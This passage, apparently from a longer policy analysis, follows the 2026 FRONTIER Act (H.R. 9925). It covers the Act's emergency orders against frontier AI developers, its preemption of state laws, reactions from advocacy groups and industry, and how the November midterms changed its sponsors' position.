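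Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. The developer would normally have had a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April and has to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order expires by 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 10 April, it lasts until 9 July, and renewing it requires a new finding of danger.

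The developer cannot challenge the provisional order in court before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for up to 45 days before any judge considered the evidence. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

In return, companies would get some protection from improvised federal restrictions, because Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, although the sponsors did not mention that case when they announced the bill. An administration could still use export controls if it gave another reason, such as keeping a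 sensitive technology away from foreigners, and a court would then have to decide what its real reason was.

### Whistleblowers and money

ARI complained that the bill "fails to provide any avenue for whistleblowers". That is slightly too strong, because the Commerce Department would have to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a safety incident. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee for doing so. The sponsors may have left the draft's whistleblower protections for a separate bill, since the Labor Department was to handle complaints. California's and Illinois's rules on internal reporting channels would probably survive section 9, because they concern how companies treat employees.

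The sponsors also replaced CAISI with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. This official would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, auditors and changes to models, but the bill authorizes no budget beyond registration fees from large developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could add money later, but the office would need it quickly to meet its first deadlines.

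### Reactions to the bill

Within a week, Lori Trahan's office had collected praise from AI policy groups in *What They're Saying*. Bullock, who had judged the draft net-negative, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but still saw flaws and expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".

Encode AI had signed earlier letters against preemption, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, though he said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. This would remove one of ARI's main objections and add little burden for companies, which already have to comply with SB 53.

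Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, went further and backed the bill. Its analysis, which Lori Trahan's office quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, called for binding rules on frontier models before and after their release. In June the group had worried that the draft would stop states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation. The bill's Section 9 still blocks such rules when they concern catastrophic risk, so the sponsors met only part of the original objection.

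Industry was less committed. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep working with the sponsors, but it did not endorse the bill.

Demand Progress and Public Citizen do not appear to have taken public positions on the FRONTIER Act. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* had attacked the June draft for relying on a federal government that kept failing to pass AI protections. The groups Trahan's office quoted in July include none of the unions or large consumer and children's organizations that signed the June letter. Their silence could mean that the bill had become less objectionable or that they saw little chance of it passing.

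### The letter's influence

The sponsors narrowed preemption after the letter, and some of the changes match what its signers wanted. For example, the bill protects state laws on children, and the largest bloc of signers was groups working on children's safety and related causes. Scott Peters credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill.

There is better evidence that Public Knowledge and Bullock influenced the bill. Trahan thanked Public Knowledge by name and called its feedback "a big reason" for the bill's strength. The new clause closely follows the "one-to-one" preemption that Bullock had proposed. The sponsors' July announcement does not mention the Demand Progress letter.

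The signers had not asked for this bill either: they wanted a federal floor, but section 9 sets a permanent ceiling on the subjects it covers. The letter may have helped by showing Trahan how many of her usual allies opposed the draft, but 203 state legislators, ARI, leading House Democrats and several large unions were telling her much the same thing. The public record is not enough to separate the letter's effect from theirs.

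### Congress and the White House after July

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of 9 September. House committees approved 11 AI bills or measures over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was probably not among the 11, since LegiScan still listed it as pending in committee on 9 September.

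It also had many rivals, including the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, Senator Blackburn's draft and the framework that House Democrats had promised. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House was negotiating a different bargain, which would block state AI laws in exchange for passing the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, along with federal age checks. The NO FAKES Act would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voices and likenesses. Concerns about child safety and digital likenesses had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, so the offer could have won over some who had opposed it, but free speech groups objected.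 The White House does not appear to have endorsed or opposed the FRONTIER Act.

Federal agencies kept trying to weaken state laws without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its overdue policy statement. In the proposal, the commission argues that federal law implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that law in May. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

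Broadband Breakfast's 29 November account of the preemption fight mentions no attempt to repeat the 2025 plan to put a ban in the annual defense bill. Congress could still attach one to a year-end bill, but supporters would again need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The November elections and a federal floor

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms and will take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result "won't end America's AI patchwork" but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

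Trahan's position had changed by then. On 19 November her office published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The groups that signed the June letter had asked for much the same thing. The elections are a more likely cause of the change than the letter, because they gave Trahan's party control of the next Congress and made her less dependent on Republican votes in the House.

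A floor would be hard to apply where a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Illinois requires a yearly audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act covers only those that also spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over that period would need an audit under the state law but not the federal one. But a very large company would face more frequent and more thorough audits under the federal law. Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions, and who would do so.

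Companies would also lose the uniform standard that Obernolte's office promised in July. Obernolte accepted mandatory rules in return for preemption, so Trahan could lose her most important Republican partner if the bill set only a floor for state rules.

H.R. 9925 will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Even with Democratic majorities, a new bill would probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump could still veto it.
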